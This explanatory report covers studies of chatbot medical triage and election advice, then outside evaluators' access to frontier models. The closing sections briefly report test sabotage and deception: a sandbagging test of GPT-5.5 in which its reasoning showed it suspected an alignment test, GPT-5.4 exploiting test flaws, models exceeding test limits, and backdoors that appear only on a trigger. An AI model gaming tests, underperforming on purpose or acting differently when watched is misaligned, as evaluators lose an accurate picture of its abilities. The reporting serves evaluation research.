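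### 1,298 people and ten imaginary illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study led from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about an illness, imagined having it, and decided what might be wrong and which of five options to take, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

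Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best option for each. The illnesses included a common cold, gallstones and bleeding around the brain, and every scenario contained some irrelevant detail. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might cause each set of symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

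The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most people did two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

The models did well at naming conditions when they got the full scenario directly, and less well at choosing where to go.

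| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best option for care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means they named one in a little under half of cases. People using the models chose the best option for care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

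The chatbots didn't help people choose where to go, and people who used them were worse at working out what was wrong. Active Site's novices also gained little in the laboratory from models that did well on written tests. The Oxford scoring rule somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people, because an answer needs only one match and a longer list is more likely to contain one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group was scored by the same rule and still did better than the people who used chatbots.

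### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened when people described their symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

More of it happened when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people chose barely better than at random.

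In one example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, though the researchers present the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache began.

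The team also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

Simulated patients did not predict real people's results any better. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its success on a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong about where to seek care.

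The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. Somebody in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the study came out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. Better questions from a model could plausibly fix the first problem. Fixing the second also depends on how clearly its answers show which suggestion matters most.

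### Sixty cases for ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health guidance to the public. A team at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its advice on triage, or how urgently someone needs care.

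The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to set the correct urgency for each of the 60 cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the doctors' agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In half of the cases, either of two neighbouring urgency levels counted as correct. The main results come from the other half, which had only one correct level.

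The team then varied details that shouldn't affect the medical answer: the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The combinations gave 16 variants of each case, or 960 conversations in total.

| Correct advice | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
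| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health underrated the illness in 33 of 64 answers, which is the 51.6% figure that made the news. The 64 answers come from 16 variants of each of just four case descriptions, which cover two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32.

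One of the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, so the team added four textbook ones, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. With these included, it underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither this percentage nor the original one estimates how often it misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) acknowledges that the tool handled clear-cut emergencies well, but still says that it underrated more than half of the cases needing emergency care, which is true only of the original two illnesses.

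The same reviewer pointed out that most of the variations hardly changed the answers, so the 960 conversations are much weaker evidence than 960 different cases would be. In the borderline cases, a relative's reassurance did raise the share of answers that moved to a different level, from 3.3% to 13.3%, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. The team found no significant effect of race or gender, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one.

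They also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when users mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, and 39 of those came from two of the seven scenarios. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for that is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that the banner was unreliable. The banner appeared in 17% of conversations in which the user had active suicidal thoughts and mentioned a method, and in 24% of those with active thoughts but no method, but each figure depends on a single scenario that triggered the banner.

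### OpenAI's reply and a second test of the same cases

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that OpenAI said people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it welcomes independent research and continuously updates the model.

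The complaint about the format is fair, because the prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied to a similar objection from reviewers that real users give messier and less complete information, so the tool is unlikely to do better with them. The Oxford transcripts support their claim about the information users give, but a chatbot that can ask questions might recover some of what people leave out.

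*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format matters by giving the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original prompt and several alternatives. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. For the four emergency descriptions, the table shows how many of the 12 answers recommended the emergency department. Where it shows two numbers, the two AI graders disagreed.

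| Case | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share underrated | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In free answers to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, see a clinician the same day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. The graders had to assign each answer one of four urgency levels and often chose "within 24–48 hours", which counts as underrating an emergency. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they always chose the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models produced a new answer each time, so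 the advice itself may also have changed.

Format can also have the opposite effect. In the same team's earlier experiment, which used a different asthma case, three of five models rarely or never chose the emergency department when answering with a letter, but recommended it every time when answering in their own words. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but withdrew that as a general claim after the second experiment.

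They also dispute the standard for asthma. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers thought a patient who could still speak in full sentences could wait to be seen later the same day. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three who had worked from guidelines, but it matters because the asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 underrated answers.

But format doesn't explain everything. On the asthma case with measurements, the six newer models recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of its 16 answers to variants of that prompt. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. OpenAI may well have fixed this failure by changing the model, but people who used the product in January got the advice the team recorded.

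### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, its own test of health advice, in May 2025, well before it launched ChatGPT Health. It built the test with 262 doctors from 60 countries. HLTH (2025) reports that the test contains 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, or about ten per conversation. The model must answer the user's last message in each conversation.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. They work for Synduct, which makes a medical assistant and used the benchmark to test it. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is

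points earned ÷ total of all the positive points

and anything below zero counts as zero. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, but takes away 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. A model that only recommends an ambulance scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. One that asks about the pain and then suggests waiting has 5 − 8 = −3 points, so it scores zero.

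The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, missing information and uncertainty. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, who works on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, praised the rubrics and the breakdown of errors by theme.

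That breakdown is useful because an average can hide serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that the best models' average HealthBench score doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies. OpenAI's own benchmark had therefore pointed to the weakness that Mount Sinai later investigated.

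GPT-4.1 marks the answers. It agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, but they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed over 60,000 of the doctors' judgements and found that they disagreed on whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. The figure was 25.8% for emergencies and 30% for conversations in which the model should have asked for more information. The odds of a disagreement were about two and a half times as high when information was missing or ambiguous, and incomplete descriptions are common in real use.

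### What each design includes

| | Oxford study | Mount Sinai study | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages | Members of the public | Doctors | Simulated, from situations that doctors listed |
| Incomplete descriptions | Yes, whatever people left out | Half the cases had no measurements, but all were well organised | Yes, in some conversations |
| Could the model ask a question and get an answer? | Yes | No | No |
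| Standard of urgency | One of five options | One or two of four levels | Doctors classified emergencies, then a rubric for each conversation |
| What it measures | People's decisions | The product's advice | The quality of one reply |

HealthBench includes incomplete descriptions and gives a model credit for noticing them, which the Mount Sinai prompt didn't allow. It also has a medical standard for emergencies, although its overall score combines urgency with many other qualities. It doesn't include real users, so it can't measure whether someone understands or follows the advice. HealthBench would give a model credit for mentioning the right condition even if the person then left it out of their answer, as could happen in the Oxford study.

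OpenAI's main objection to the Mount Sinai study partly applies to HealthBench too. Some HealthBench conversations include earlier messages, but the model writes only one reply, and nobody answers its questions. The Oxford study allowed real conversation and found that people did no better with a chatbot than without one. But it used much older models, so neither outside study settles how well people would do with OpenAI's current product.

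### Later tests

Newer tests have mostly kept the single-message design. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot with messages that contained every fact it needed to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence had also given little warning of errors in earlier testing, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

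*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the mistakes of OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors, tended towards caution. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. The result suggests that this kind of test doesn't make every product underrate emergencies.

OpenAI has also extended its own testing. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes newer models as better at recognising when a situation may need urgent attention. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate (Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*).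 But these users were doctors, so the figure is weak evidence of how the public would fare.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want evaluators to write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it gives advice. This would address OpenAI's complaint about single prompts with little extra work, and every model would get the same information, but it wouldn't show what people do with the advice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release. This is slower, but they collected the data for their own study in less than two months.

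## Elections: tests of what chatbots tell voters

The right answer to a voter's question can change overnight, for example when a registration deadline passes. A model's training ends long before polling day, so for current information it depends on web pages it finds while answering, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*.

An American civic group found many errors in chatbots' answers to voters. AISI found that people who used chatbots to research political issues learned as much as people who used a search engine. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that chatbots give biased voting advice. These findings are compatible because the three bodies measured different things.

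### Seven platforms and 63 races

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven AI platforms during the campaign for the November 2026 midterms. The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by the nonprofit's founder, reports that the team had collected 151,872 answers by late October, covering every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships.

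The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. This stopped them from inventing trick questions, but people may not talk to a chatbot the way they type into a search box. Close races also get a lot of press coverage, so there is plenty of material for a chatbot to draw on. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures, which the 63 races don't include.

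In a sample of answers from October, 13.9% of those about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

Error rates varied widely between platforms. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each platform supplied the same number of answers, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% across the other four.

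Gardner's October summary does not include the full methodology, which is planned for a final report after the vote. The methodology matters because a checker has to compare each answer about registration with the rule that applied in the relevant state on the day the chatbot answered. A checker using a carelessly dated answer key would mark some correct answers wrong and miss some real errors.

The team also asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The platforms refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An accuracy score based only on completed answers would not show this gap.

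The researchers tested how platforms respond to common political attacks, but they used only attacks on Democratic candidates, in ten races. On these questions, the platforms cited reference sites such as Wikipedia much less and local news more, and 8.3% of citations went to partisan outlets. The results can't show whether attacks on Republicans would have had the same effect.

### The developer interface and the app

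A chatbot's error rate can also depend on whether researchers test it through the developer interface or through the app or website that the public uses.

A developer interface lets a programmer send text to a model and get the answer back, usually to build another product. The programmer decides what to add, such as web search or standing instructions. In a consumer app, the company has already made those choices and may also show a notice directing voters to an official website. The same model can therefore give a good answer in the app and an outdated one through the interface.

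Testers like developer interfaces because a program can send thousands of questions through them. In 2024, about 50 experts, including election officials, tested five models this way. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but argued that many other services use them. That is a good reason to test the interfaces, as long as nobody presents the results as what an ordinary chatbot user would see.

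The effect of the choice of version depends on what the developer interface leaves out. If it omits only a notice with a link to an official website, voters lose some help, but the answer would contain the wrong date either way. Missing web search would matter much more. Gardner's summary does not include which version of each platform the researchers used, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Sending the same questions through both versions on the same day and publishing both error rates would be the cleanest way to measure the effect.

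Consumer products also change during a campaign. In mid-October, Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would get state-specific voting details from Democracy Works, which supplies election information. An October sample could include answers from before and after such a change. If only the app received the new data, a test through the developer interface would miss the improvement.

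### Answers that expire

Other tests before the midterms produced different error rates, partly because the tasks differed. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure is not directly comparable with 13.9%, because an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers, although accuracy was improving.

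ISD, a research organisation, collected 2,400 answers about ten states. It chose some of the states because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change through lawsuits or new laws. This is a good way to find outdated answers, but it probably gives a higher error rate than a random selection of states would.

The Washington Post gave six chatbots a harder task, which was to write complete voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides and found that the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The companies' partnerships with suppliers of official data did not prevent significant errors. Many of the mistakes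 came from websites that appeared to be partly written by AI.

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that almost everybody believed at the time. On 20 October the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its polls. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that, among answers collected since 24 July, the firm's figures appeared in 869 answers about 15 races. Copilot repeated them 298 times, ChatGPT 258 times and Gemini 13 times. The chatbots had mostly taken the numbers from websites that collect polls, and major news organisations had used them too, so a careful human reader would probably have made the same mistake. The nonprofit found no change up to the day of the admission. Its data ended that day, so they don't show how quickly the platforms dropped the fake polls.

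Outdated information does the most harm when many people are asking. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting in a one-week sample from before mid-October. On Election Day the share was more than 5%. Many deadlines had passed by then, so an answer that was correct in September could lead someone to try to register too late. A single error rate for the whole campaign would give too little weight to errors in its last days.

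Evaluators can't easily repeat an election test after the vote the way they can repeat an old biology test on a new model, because a model that searches the web for a candidate will find out who won.

### What 2,858 people learned

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, AISI researchers Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to look up information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, a smaller share of people, 9%, named chatbots, while 54% named television.

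The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. In the main one, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. The other two topics showed how much ratings would change without any research.

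Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the effect was almost the same size whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the units of the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the search group.

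That interval is consistent with chatbots having been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues write that it "fully encloses" the range of differences they had defined beforehand as negligible. Showing that two methods are equivalent normally requires the reverse, an interval that fits inside the negligible range. Unless the wording is a mistake, the trial detected no difference but didn't rule out a modest one.

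Doing research also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount in both groups. Without the search group, the shift might have looked like evidence that chatbots push people to the left.

Another trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people believed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but warns that other research by the institute suggests models are getting more persuasive.

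The chatbots in the study generally couldn't search the web, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so both sides of the comparison have changed. One of the nine authors worked at Anthropic, which made one of the models. The sessions were short, and the study covered one country and one election. Its four subjects also suited models without web access because, unlike polling hours and lists of candidates, the facts about climate change or COVID-19 policy change slowly and appear in a lot of older text.

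### Two parties out of many

In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested whether chatbots match voters with the right party, and published the results eight days before the general election of 29 October. *AP warns* (2025) compares four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that check a voter's opinions against the parties' positions.

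The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Several other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025).

The 56% is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on which voters the authority's staff simulated. If they had used equal numbers of voters matching each of ten parties, one of any two given parties should have come first 20% of the time. If most of the voters had agreed with the PVV, 56% could have been too low. The perfect matches are better evidence, because the right answer was obvious and the chatbots missed it.

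Voting tools aren't neutral either, because somebody has to choose the statements and decide how much each counts. Two tools can therefore give the same voter different advice, and a chatbot that occasionally differed from StemWijzer might not be wrong. But no sensible choice of statements would explain why a chatbot almost never recommends a party to voters who agree completely with that party.

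The authority didn't accuse the companies of favouring anyone. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* quotes it as saying that the shortcomings "are a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate". DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority still advised people not to use chatbots to choose a party.

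How much this matters depends on how many people ask chatbots whom or what to vote for. In Anthropic's October sample, only about 0.01% of US conversations included such a request, roughly one for every 50 conversations about elections. Dutch voters may well ask more often, because they have many more parties to choose from and are used to online voting tools.

### Accuracy, effect and balance

| | US midterm test | UK study | Dutch test |
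|---|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Errors in answers | Changes in people's beliefs | Which party came first |
| Compared with | The facts and rules | Internet search | Two voting tools |
| Real users | No | Yes | No |
| Main result | 13.9% of voting-logistics answers wrong or outdated | No detectable difference from search | Same two parties first in over 56% of cases |

A single chatbot could produce all three results by explaining immigration policy correctly, giving last year's registration deadline, and recommending the PVV to a Christian Democrat.

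The UK result is an average, which can hide rare but serious mistakes. If 94 people in 100 get good information and six get a misleading answer, the group may still end up better informed. Those six answers matter less when the subject is climate policy, since a slightly mistaken belief can be corrected later. But a voter who is given the wrong date and arrives a day late can't vote, however well informed the other 94 are.

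The US test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether voters would have done better without a chatbot. People make mistakes on their own too, by misreading official websites or relying on old news stories. If, for example, they got the deadline wrong 20% of the time, a chatbot that was wrong 14% of the time would be an improvement, but Claude's one-in-three rate would not. The test also didn't measure whether people believed the answers or checked them.

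The Dutch test comes closest to the point at which voters choose, but nobody followed the advice. In the UK survey, 60% of those who had used chatbots for political information said they felt no influence on how they intended to vote. People often misjudge what influences them, so this is weak evidence that bad recommendations are harmless.

Researchers could combine these measurements in a trial a few weeks before an election. They would give voters real questions about their own ballot, assign each voter to use a chatbot or a search engine, and then check what the voters believed about deadlines, candidates and parties. Like the Oxford study of medical advice, the trial would measure both whether the answers were right and what people did with them. The researchers would need to correct every false belief in the few weeks before anyone voted.

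## What evaluators may see, test and publish

The groups that tested what chatbots tell voters did not need permission, because anyone can use those chatbots. Testing a closed model before its release, or without its filters, requires the developer's agreement, and the terms of these agreements vary widely.

Outside evaluators work under roughly six sets of conditions.

| Condition | What an evaluator can do | What stays out of reach |
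|---|---|---|
| Public product | See what ordinary users get | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any model not yet released |
| Developer interface | Ask thousands of questions with controlled settings | The app's own search, instructions and notices |
| External filters off | Test requests that the filters would block | Anything the model still refuses because of its training |
| Helpful-only model | Measure ability without refusals | How well the released version's safeguards work |
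| Internal documents | Check the developer's claims against its records | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| A place inside the company | Test live systems and question the people who run them | Freedom to publish everything found there |

Tests of health or election advice need the version that the public uses, so the conditions lower in the table are not better for every evaluation. A model's abilities may also stay hidden after the external filters are switched off, as SecureBio found when GPT-5.5 kept refusing protein-design tasks.

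### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe these arrangements. It distinguishes three meanings of "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send text to the model and read what comes back. It can include helpful-only versions and the model's written reasoning, which can make the testing deeper than the name suggests. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all the model's internal calculations.

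| Level | Model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and written reasoning | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance, mainly about obvious dangers |
| AL2 | Adds further training, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and model settings | At least 20 business days | A better estimate of what the model can do and how its safeguards hold up under attack |
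| AL3 | Adds all internal calculations and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and a check on the developer's own results |

Charnock and colleagues suggested AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without much risk to security. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

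Even the lowest level, AL1, requires more access than evaluators usually get. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the AL1 minimum. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and details of known weaknesses, which is access that belongs in AL2. A single grade would hide these differences, so it seems more useful to report the three parts separately.

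As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside testing, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions rather than levels. These conditions include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The standard also recommends disclosing the model's standing instructions, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. This is flexible, but a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about how much access or disclosure is enough.

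### How limited access hides an ability

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for something dangerous in one of every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never getting such instructions. If a million users each tried once, about 100 would get them.

An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities may be able to measure its chance of success without waiting for it to succeed. If the model assigns a 30% probability to the right option on a multiple-choice question, a single query shows this, whereas an estimate from 20 ordinary attempts would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The advantage is smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability then varies with the reasoning they write on each attempt.

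Some behaviour is hard to find by asking a model questions. A model may have a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and a tester who never types the trigger won't see it. Further training can also bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when asked. An attacker may be able to do this training on an open-weight model, or on a closed one if the developer sells training as a service, so an evaluator who can't do the same could underestimate the danger.

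An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may be more reassured by a good result than one who can also read its reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead the company to remove its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition.

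Evaluators also need to know how to run the model. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with software that condenses earlier work as a task gets longer, and an evaluator without such software could mistake a loss of context for a lack of skill. OpenAI therefore shares advice on getting the best performance and asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own agent software. This makes evaluators less likely to miss abilities, but it also makes them rely on the company for advice about how to test its product. Trying other software too would make them somewhat less dependent on that advice.

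More access can also lower an estimate. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successful attempts had exploited flaws in the tests. Excluding those attempts cut the estimate to about six hours.

### A week or a month

Evaluators who have only a few weeks can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, build software to suit the model, or repeat everything that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues expect tests of up to three weeks to find mostly obvious problems.

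Developers have reasons to keep tests short. A longer test needs more support staff and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluator reports on a version nobody will use. Deeper access can save some time, since seeing word probabilities reduces the number of attempts needed, but an evaluator with five days can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal documents.

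The delay would matter less if evaluators kept access to the same model after its release. They could then finish slower tests, and others could repeat the work. This would show whether the quick tests had missed anything, though it wouldn't prevent a dangerous release.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers worry about leaks. Researchers have used the word probabilities from a closed model to work out details of its internal structure. An evaluator who works with several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another, and a helpful-only model could be dangerous if it leaked. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving evaluators only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it.

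Tests can also get out of control, as AISI's did in July. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits.

If evaluators send private questions through a developer's interface, the developer receives them in readable form, and the questions might end up in future training data. A promise not to store them helps only if the developer keeps it perfectly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator.

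Their method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts, then sends in its own material through an encrypted connection. Code runs only if both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only permitted functions that can't send data out. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

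Google used this method to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One test used private questions from the industry group MLCommons, and another used questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content in the local context. An earlier trial in 2024, with AISI and Anthropic, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset, so neither side risked much. Trask and colleagues believe the Gemini evaluation was the first to protect one organisation's closed frontier model and another's private test at the same time.

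The secrecy holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break it. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust that no chip manufacturer would help Google read their questions. Receiving only overall scores also has a scientific drawback, because the evaluator can't check the transcripts for cheating, refusals or signs that the model recognised the test.

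In classified subjects such as nuclear weapons, a developer may be unable to judge its own model's answers. A government could write the questions and mark the answers, but explaining a failure in detail might reveal the secret it wanted to protect. If it reported only that the model had failed, the developer would have little idea what to fix. Outsiders would have to trust the government's conclusion almost entirely.

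### Working inside the company

Some risks depend on how a developer uses its own models. Companies let agents write code and run experiments on internal systems, and an outsider who receives only a checkpoint can't tell whether anyone is watching those agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks.

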